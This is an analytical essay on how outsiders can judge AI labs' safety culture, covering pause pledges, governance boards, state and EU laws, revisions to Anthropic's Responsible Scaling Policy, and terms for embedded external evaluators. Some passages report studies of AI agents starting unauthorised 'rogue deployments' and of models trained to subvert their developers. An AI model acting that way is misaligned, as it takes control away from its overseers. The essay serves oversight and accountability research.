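Suppose a lab promises to pause if its next model turns out to be dangerous. If outsiders believe the promise, their trust is worth 10 to the lab. If the model does turn out to be dangerous, pausing would cost the lab 12 in lost business, and it values avoiding the risk at 8.

| What happens | Trust | Lost business | Avoided risk | Total for the lab |
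|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders believe the lab, and it pauses | 10 | −12 | 8 | 6 |
| Outsiders believe the lab, and it breaks its word | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Outsiders do not believe the lab, and it does not pause | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once the lab has the trust, it gains 4 by breaking its word. Outsiders who foresee this will not trust it, so it ends up with nothing. If the lab were sure to face a penalty of more than 4 for breaking the promise, it would pause, outsiders could believe it, and it would end up with 6 instead of nothing. A lab that valued the avoided risk at only 1 would not agree to such a penalty, because pausing would leave it with 10 − 12 + 1 = −1.

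A lab's decision to accept a constraint is therefore much stronger evidence about its priorities than its later obedience, since a careless lab would also obey if the penalty were large enough. Outsiders may not mind that obedience reveals so little, because a strong constraint protects them whatever the lab's culture.

### Who can change the rules

How much discretion a lab has given up depends less on how firmly it words a rule than on who can loosen it.

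| Constraint, from weakest to strongest | Who can loosen it | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| A policy the lab can revise alone | The lab | The controls each company sets up under the White House Accord |
| Revision with public notice and reasons | The lab, if it explains itself | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
| A board or trust that can block decisions | Its members, or whoever can replace them | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, OpenAI's foundation |
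| A legal duty with penalties | Legislators, and the lab where the law lets it write its own rules | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the EU's AI Act |
| An outsider's veto | The outsider | Regulators' power to block models, as Anthropic's chief executive has proposed |

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is weaker than it looks. Donald Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that receives reports from both. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. It does not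 set a common auditor or testing method, so the companies have a lot of say over how anyone checks them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes part of the terms as "police yourselves". The government's later deadline for hiring auditors adds some pressure, and the accord leaves open turning its measures into law.

### Trusts and boards

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. The trust gained new powers in 2026. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company needs the trust's approval when it chooses outside reviewers for its risk reports, and the trust can also request such a review. Since February, the trust and the board have both had to approve any report that relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models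 pose much of the same risk anyway. This requirement is a useful check because every lab can use that argument as an excuse.

But the trust does not control the policy that gives it these powers. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The trustees' main protection is their say over who sits on the board. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said a large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

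Since a restructuring in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation has controlled OpenAI and appointed its directors. The foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model. On paper, this power is stronger than any that Anthropic's policy gives its trust. But when the structure took effect, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so the committee depended largely on people who were also responsible for the business.

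A legal power to block is also of little use if the consequences of using it are too severe. OpenAI's nonprofit board had to take Sam Altman back in November 2023 after most of the staff threatened to leave. Directors who remember this might hesitate to overrule executives about a launch.

### Laws that make labs follow their own rules

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. The lab cannot waive this duty, and the state's attorney general can take the lab to court. But the lab writes the framework itself, and a July 2025 analysis for the California Assembly noted that the bill did not prescribe any particular standards for these plans. SB 53 therefore makes it risky for a lab to quietly ignore its own rules, but the lab can still loosen them if it publishes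 any material change and the justification for it within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the European Union, companies must comply with the AI Act, and the voluntary code of practice is one way to show that they do. The European Commission can judge whether a lab's measures are adequate and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, that would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model on the European market, which comes close to giving an outsider a veto.

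### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a passage requiring the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The October 2024 version kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

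Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that a demanding standard for protecting model weights is now among the recommendations, but that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. The company also added a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and a requirement to publish risk reports every three to six months.

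It still commits to delay its work in some circumstances. These mainly concern "highly capable" models, which the policy defines by their ability to speed up AI research dramatically.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
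| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk | Match their level of safety, and delay if necessary |
| A rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close race with at least one careless rival | No commitment to delay |

The policy does not list the last situation, but none of its commitments to delay would apply there. Commercial pressure would also be greatest in that situation. Anthropic decides for itself which situation it is in, and acknowledges that it will often lack the information to be sure.

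In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. It appears to have done so in November, when it postponed the start of training for its next model until January. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, so investors at least did not punish it for the delay.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

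Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite when it announced version 3.0. First, its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial did not settle whether the risk was high. Second, governments had become less interested in regulating AI. Third, some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which said that the highest level of protection for model weights was "currently not possible".

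Anthropic says that it could have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Admitting that it could not keep a promise was more honest than loosening the definitions. Competition clearly mattered too. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

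Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe that it broke its commitments, as thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some concluded that no lab's safety commitments are worth anything. An Anthropic employee had replied to such criticism in advance in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointing out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned in its text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But the employee also conceded that people could easily think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression. One commenter objected that it was more than an impression, because Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding and that he should hold the company to it.

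If both accounts are accurate, the written policy left Anthropic more discretion than its own staff believed or admitted. The original pledge could still have been sincere. Like the government's announcement about the flood plain, it may have been the best plan in 2023, when the models it concerned were still some way off, and then become too burdensome to keep once they were close and rivals had them too. Readers could have foreseen this from the clause about revision, but not from the policy's firmest sentence alone.

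Anthropic still has a good record of announcing and explaining its changes, which outsiders can follow in its changelog. It revised the policy four more times from February 24 to July 8, 2026. In April it strengthened the trust, but in July it stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance see the unredacted risk reports. The policy now requires that at least 200 employees see them. Anthropic said some of the material is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

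Two other changes loosened or narrowed a rule shortly before it might have mattered. In May 2025, Anthropic decided that its stricter security standard did not have to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders, the same month it first activated that standard. In May 2026, it rewrote its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. A model used to meet the threshold if it could "significantly help" a capable team, but now it must be able to replace scarce experts, which looks harder. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were in use by mid-June. Anthropic said of the first change that few employees could steal a model, and of the second that the new threshold better reflected the danger it had in mind. These reasons may be good, but when a lab can change its rules at such moments, outsiders can't be sure why it did.

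The law does not necessarily prevent this. Anthropic meets the requirements of SB 53 and similar laws through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Outsiders who want to know which promises a court could enforce should start with that framework rather than the better-known policy.

### Does support for regulation show good faith?

When a lab supports a law, it asks the state to take away some of the lab's discretion. This is informative if the law would constrain the lab and the lab's support helps to pass it.

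A lab gives up little by supporting a mild law. SB 53 followed SB 1047, a stricter bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. The earlier bill would have required labs to test their models for safety and build in "kill switches", according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic gave it only qualified support and later endorsed SB 53. Anthropic says voluntary policies like its own helped inform SB 53, so it was endorsing a law that mostly required what it already did.

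SB 53 exempts small start-ups, because its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Mayer Brown, 2025). This makes it a poor example of what critics often suspect, that large labs support regulation because it burdens their rivals. The law does burden large rivals, especially those that had done the least before it passed. But a careful lab could welcome this for honest reasons as well as commercial ones, so the burden on rivals does not by itself discredit the lab's support.

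The suspicion is stronger for rules that favour a lab's business model. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the federal government's voluntary review of new models did not explicitly include models that anyone can download. Some people argued that customers might therefore turn to "government-approved" closed models. A lab that sells closed models could support such a scheme without caring about safety.

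A lab may also back a weak national law because that law would override stricter state laws. Outsiders can test for this by asking whether the lab wants the national law to set a minimum that states may exceed or a maximum that they may not. Only support for a minimum clearly reduces the lab's discretion.

In late November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed principles for legislation that would go much further than any existing law. The principles, set out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, include mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that regulators could veto a model's commercial release, and even its training or internal use, if they judged the risk unacceptable. The proposal also goes further than the accord Amodei had signed two months earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing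 the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

How much the proposal reveals depends on its chance of becoming law. Suppose such a law would cost Anthropic 100, and Amodei's support makes it 1 percentage point more likely to pass. The expected cost of his support is then only 1, so even a careless lab would offer it to gain trust worth 10. If Congress were about to vote and his support raised the chances by 20 points, the expected cost would be 20, more than the trust is worth. Outsiders can therefore learn more from whether a lab still supports a strict law when it is close to passing, and whether its lobbyists ask for the same text as its chief executive.

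Anthropic could also give an outside body a veto by contract, without waiting for a law, but that would bind Anthropic and not its rivals, a position it gave up in February. Amodei's essay instead announces steps that the company controls, such as waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for research on future ones. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that he calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. That view is consistent with asking for a rule that binds everyone and refusing one that binds only Anthropic, but a careless lab could give the same explanation.

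### When keeping discretion is safer

A lab may refuse to bind itself because it expects the rule to be wrong. Nobody has managed the risks of such powerful models before, so a rule written in 2023 may require a useless test or miss a danger that appeared in 2026. A lab that followed the rule could be less safe than one that used its judgement.

Anthropic's first policy is a small example. It required evaluations every three months, which the company found led teams to run frequent tests at the expense of more thorough ones. One round was three days late, and Anthropic (2026) reported this as a failure to follow the policy to the letter. It said the extra days had produced better tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months. Anthropic was judging its own lapse, but its explanation is plausible, and a fine for every missed deadline would have encouraged the company to rush.

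Suppose a fixed rule would require the wrong decision in 30% of cases. Without the rule, a careful lab would decide wrongly in 10% of cases and a careless lab in 60%, mostly by giving in to commercial pressure. The careful lab is right to think the rule would make it less safe. But an outsider who considers the two kinds of lab equally likely expects errors in 35% of cases without the rule, so she is right to want it. If the careful lab refuses the rule for safety and the careless lab refuses it for profit, she can't tell them apart by their refusals.

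But rules can stay flexible if someone other than the lab makes the exceptions. Many countries responded to the problem Kydland and Prescott described by letting an independent central bank set interest rates, because it can react to events without having to win the next election. A trust or regulator could likewise set aside a bad safety rule without profiting from the launch. Anthropic accepts much of this argument. Version 3.0 of its policy says the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide whether each developer's case for safety is adequate.

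A lab that rejects both fixed rules and outside judges is harder to defend, though an outside judge can be badly informed or politically motivated. The US government, for instance, restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 and reversed itself 18 days later. A lab that distrusts regulators for this reason could still give up some discretion by making its rules harder to loosen than to tighten. If stricter rules took effect at once and looser ones had to wait 90 days, for example, the lab could not loosen a threshold just before a launch. Anthropic's policy allows either kind of change to take effect on the day the company publishes it.

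## What can evaluators inside a lab establish?

A lab that admits outside evaluators no longer decides alone what the public learns about it. But evaluators will learn little about its safety culture if they only test its models. They also need to see how its staff make decisions.

### Testing models and observing people

Most outside evaluators have tested models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR access to the model and its unedited reasoning, and answered a questionnaire. METR worked under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

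Such tests have limits even as evidence about models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, who finds it very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the test setting. They are even weaker evidence about the people in charge. An evaluator who tested the model in the launch story might have confirmed that it was below the lab's 5% threshold, but she would have reached the same result at the careless lab and the careful one, because the labs differed only in how they handled the engineer's objection.

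The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between testing a model with new methods and checking how the developer did its own assessment. An evaluator who checks the developer's work can learn more about how the staff behaved, because she may notice that somebody planned a larger run and never did it. She would still have to find out who postponed it and why.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators who would follow the company's decisions about how it builds and deploys its models, speak directly to employees, and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments.

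Earlier reviews illustrate the evidence this requires. For its review of a 2025 Anthropic report on sabotage risk, METR (2025) used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR saw a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report under review.

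Existing documents are probably the best of this evidence for judging safety culture, because they were not written for an evaluator. A lab can polish its written answers, and employees can be careful in interviews. But if the lab chooses which documents to hand over, it can leave out the argument an evaluator most needs to read.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's most ambitious attempt to look inside several labs at once was a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether AI agents working inside the labs could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The pilot covered February 16 to March 16, 2026, and METR published the results in May.

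According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each lab shared its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning with METR. Each also provided non-public information about what those models could do, how the lab used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its work was progressing. Anthropic had separately invited a METR employee to work on its internal systems for three weeks, and the report also drew on that project.

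METR wrote a private report for each lab. The labs then approved which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The labs had no right to approve the public report, though METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

METR concluded that the labs' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust. It also warned that it had not designed the pilot to provide "robust accountability".

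The labs could leave silently at any point before they approved the release of their information. Since METR had written its private reports by then, a lab could apparently have read its own and then withdrawn. Suppose that ten labs join such an exercise, and that five of them have a risk score of 20 and five a score of 60, for an average of 40. If three of the riskier labs leave, the average for the rest is

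(5 × 20 + 2 × 60) / 7 ≈ 31

METR named four participants, and readers cannot tell whether a fifth took part and withdrew. If one did, the report could make the industry look about a fifth less risky than it is, even if every statement in it were accurate. A lab that stays can also benefit from being able to withdraw, because evaluators who want to keep it in the project have a reason to accommodate it.

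The labs could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR disclosed this only when it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It says that some interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without a note. This rule protects readers interested in rogue agents much better than those interested in safety culture. For example, an account of a manager dismissing a warning might not change METR's estimate of what agents could do, so it could be removed without readers being told.

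METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. Dropping weak claims is normally good practice, but METR says its need for good relations with the labs influenced its judgement calls. If it dropped weak criticism more readily than weak praise, the labs would look better than they should. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the labs on capabilities or safety, which makes a bad lab harder to identify.

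Most of these choices favour the labs, so a critical finding in the report deserves more weight than a reassuring one. METR stands by its conclusions, and readers know about the biases only because METR described them. The labs had more control under METR's earlier arrangements, some of which required it to submit entire reports for approval.

### From pledges to contracts

The labs' current programmes began with an essay Dario Amodei published on September 12, 2026. He promised to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic and wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access".

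On September 18, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. The same day, more than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on what would make evaluators "meaningfully independent". The letter's minimum conditions, quoted in AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, are that frontier AI companies do not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and that no payment depends on what it finds. The signatories, who numbered more than 200 by mid-October, also wanted evaluators to have broad access, control over their findings and protection from retaliation.

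The White House Accord of September 29 added a general promise to work with independent auditors or evaluators but did not specify how. The labs and evaluators were meanwhile negotiating the details. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as late as October 5 both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The labs feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One precaution under discussion was to have lab employees watch the evaluators at work, which might also have discouraged other employees from speaking to the evaluators.

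Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only the power to redact confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by October 8.

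On October 14, METR proposed that labs allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. The next day, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements with METR and three other research organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

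### What the two labs allow

Anthropic gives evaluators one of three levels of access. Those at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval. Only METR has the highest level, which adds employee-like access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI instead negotiated a separate assignment for each organisation.

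| Evaluator | Access | Duration | Funding | Contact with staff | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to the company's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Began by mid-October 2026 | METR's own | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Yes, with narrow redactions that METR may criticise |
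| Accenture at Anthropic | Meant to match an employee's, with details unsettled in September | – | Anthropic | Planned | Anthropic may approve reports from new evaluators |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | – | – | – | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and records | Four months | – | Pre-approved staff, and others if OpenAI is told | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
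| METR at OpenAI | One large training run | – | METR's own | – | After OpenAI's redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | – | Pre-approved researchers | Yes, but not results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal models, to monitor and debug training | – | – | Works with OpenAI's researchers | Yes, as the work progresses |

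Dashes mark unknown terms.

Six METR employees have company computers, office space and internal tools at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison describes METR's access better than its power, because Anthropic chose METR and banks cannot choose their regulators.

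OpenAI's evaluators have much narrower assignments. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is smaller than METR had proposed. Apollo will check four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of the tests that OpenAI runs on its models after training.

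These are useful questions, but they mostly concern models and the tools for testing them. thezvi points out that none of the four assignments includes checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The planned second stage of Transluce's work comes closest, because OpenAI intends to provide information on how test results influence its release decisions. That information would cover the vice-president's decision in the launch story as well as the engineer's numbers.

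### Whom evaluators can talk to

Apollo can freely discuss its work only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees at all, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

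Suppose that 100 people at a lab knew about a launch and 10 of them had doubts about it. An evaluator who interviews 8 of the 100 at random has about a 58% chance of meeting at least one doubter. If she has to choose her 8 at random from 20 people the lab has approved, and only one of the 20 had doubts, her chance falls to 40%. If none of the 20 had doubts, her chance is zero, and she may report in good faith that nobody she interviewed had objected.

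Messages missing from the test records matter as much. In the launch story, an evaluator with those records would find the 3 hits in 50 trials. The engineer's request for another week and the product manager's remark about the rival's launch would probably be in a chat channel or not recorded at all.

Apollo also cannot publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from gossip and mistakes. But an employee's account is often the only evidence of why a manager made a decision, so Apollo could publish it only if OpenAI confirmed it against its own interest. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, which METR's pilot did not guarantee.

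Anthropic lets employees treat METR's team like colleagues, which removes some of these obstacles but not the fear of speaking. Employees at either lab may remember that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the autumn, two of whom believe they were fired for their contact with outside evaluators.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It said the assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

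Nobody has agreed on a standard, as OpenAI says and Anthropic said in September. But by mid-November OpenAI had the researchers' letter and METR's proposal, and Altman had promised employee-like access without waiting for a standard. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called that promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. The agreements may still satisfy the vaguer White House Accord, which OpenAI cited when announcing them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

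### What redactions leave in

The right to publish soon faced a harder test under METR's agreement with Anthropic, or at least within the same relationship. In November, METR published the results of a months-long investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration.

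This could matter for Anthropic's obligations, because most of the remaining commitments to delay in its policy apply only to models that dramatically speed up AI research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the report and the policy and thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed that threshold already. Outsiders could hardly have concluded this from Anthropic's products, because much of the evidence concerned internal models and the company's own research.

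Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what might slow the acceleration. METR said the redactions included some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk. Readers therefore cannot check an important part of the argument, though they know roughly what is missing. Anthropic may have had a good reason, since a description of what limits its research could help a rival.

### Who pays the evaluators

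An evaluator with excellent access may still hesitate to criticise a lab that funds it. Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly because of the work's "importance and urgency", but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years.

Direct payment does not by itself violate the open letter's conditions, provided that Accenture earns the same whatever it finds. Accenture's other business is more of a concern. It helps companies and governments adopt AI, so it benefits when they trust the technology and has reasons to stay on good terms with the labs. It also plans to evaluate other developers. Accenture could withstand losing one lab as a client more easily than a small evaluator could, but a harsh report might cost it other business too.

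METR says it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. It accepts free access to models, and METR's *Featured Research* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have provided it. METR's *Updates* reports that METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. This funding makes METR much less dependent on any lab's money, but Anthropic's planned investment with Accenture is about 14 times that amount.

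Evaluators may also be biased for reasons other than money. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR also needs the labs' cooperation to do its work. An evaluator that mainly studies catastrophic risk could also be biased toward alarming findings, since they make its work seem more important.

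The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal suggests some independence. But OpenAI says that its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's work, so that work is closer to technical help than to an audit.

### What more assurance would require

Even well-funded evaluators can judge only the records they receive. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but stayed for six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than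 that of human researchers. If they had left after two days, they might never have known what was missing. OpenAI's first set may have been incomplete by accident, but they might not have been able to tell that apart from a deliberate omission.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, addresses this problem by defining four "AI Assurance Levels". They range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommended the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier AI developers and the next level as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

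For the launch story, a modest audit might establish that the lab's published test result matched the records it handed over. To rule out deception, auditors would also need evidence that nobody had deleted an earlier test, such as logs that staff could not alter. They would need to pick their own interviewees, arrive with little warning, and stay long enough to see whether managers behaved the same way when a rival was about to launch. METR's place inside Anthropic could develop into something like this, but six people cannot watch every decision in a large company. OpenAI's short assignments would need much larger changes.

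Even an audit at the highest level would leave some room for judgement. It could show that a vice-president read a warning and approved the launch anyway, but reasonable auditors might disagree about whether she was reckless.

### What a lab's terms reveal

The terms a lab accepts for an evaluation can themselves be evidence about its safety culture, because open access is riskier for a lab with more to hide. As with a penalty for skipped tests, this works only if evaluators are likely to find what a careless lab is hiding.

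A lab that chooses the interviewees and limits the scope can keep many embarrassing findings from coming out, so even a careless lab might invite evaluators on those terms. Knowing that a lab has embedded evaluators is therefore much less informative than knowing the contract's terms.

A careful lab would refuse full access if it expected to lose more from leaked trade secrets than it gained in trust, so a refusal doesn't prove carelessness. OpenAI may also have become more cautious for legal reasons. Around the time it announced its agreements, California sued it over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, claiming that the company's internal culture put growth ahead of safety. Even a careful company might hesitate to let outsiders collect candid remarks from its employees during such a case.

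By this reasoning, Anthropic's agreement with METR is better evidence of openness than OpenAI's four agreements. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, and its staff can speak to METR's team about most things. But METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports for about a year, so Anthropic could partly predict what METR would find. Anthropic also reportedly sought much more control only ten days before the announcement, and accepted these terms after evaluators and the letter's signatories had pressed for them. A lab with a worse culture might have given in to the same pressure, though it would have had more to lose.

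What happens at OpenAI when the first agreements end will be better evidence. OpenAI has said that access will deepen, and its plans with Transluce for early 2027 are specific enough for outsiders to check.
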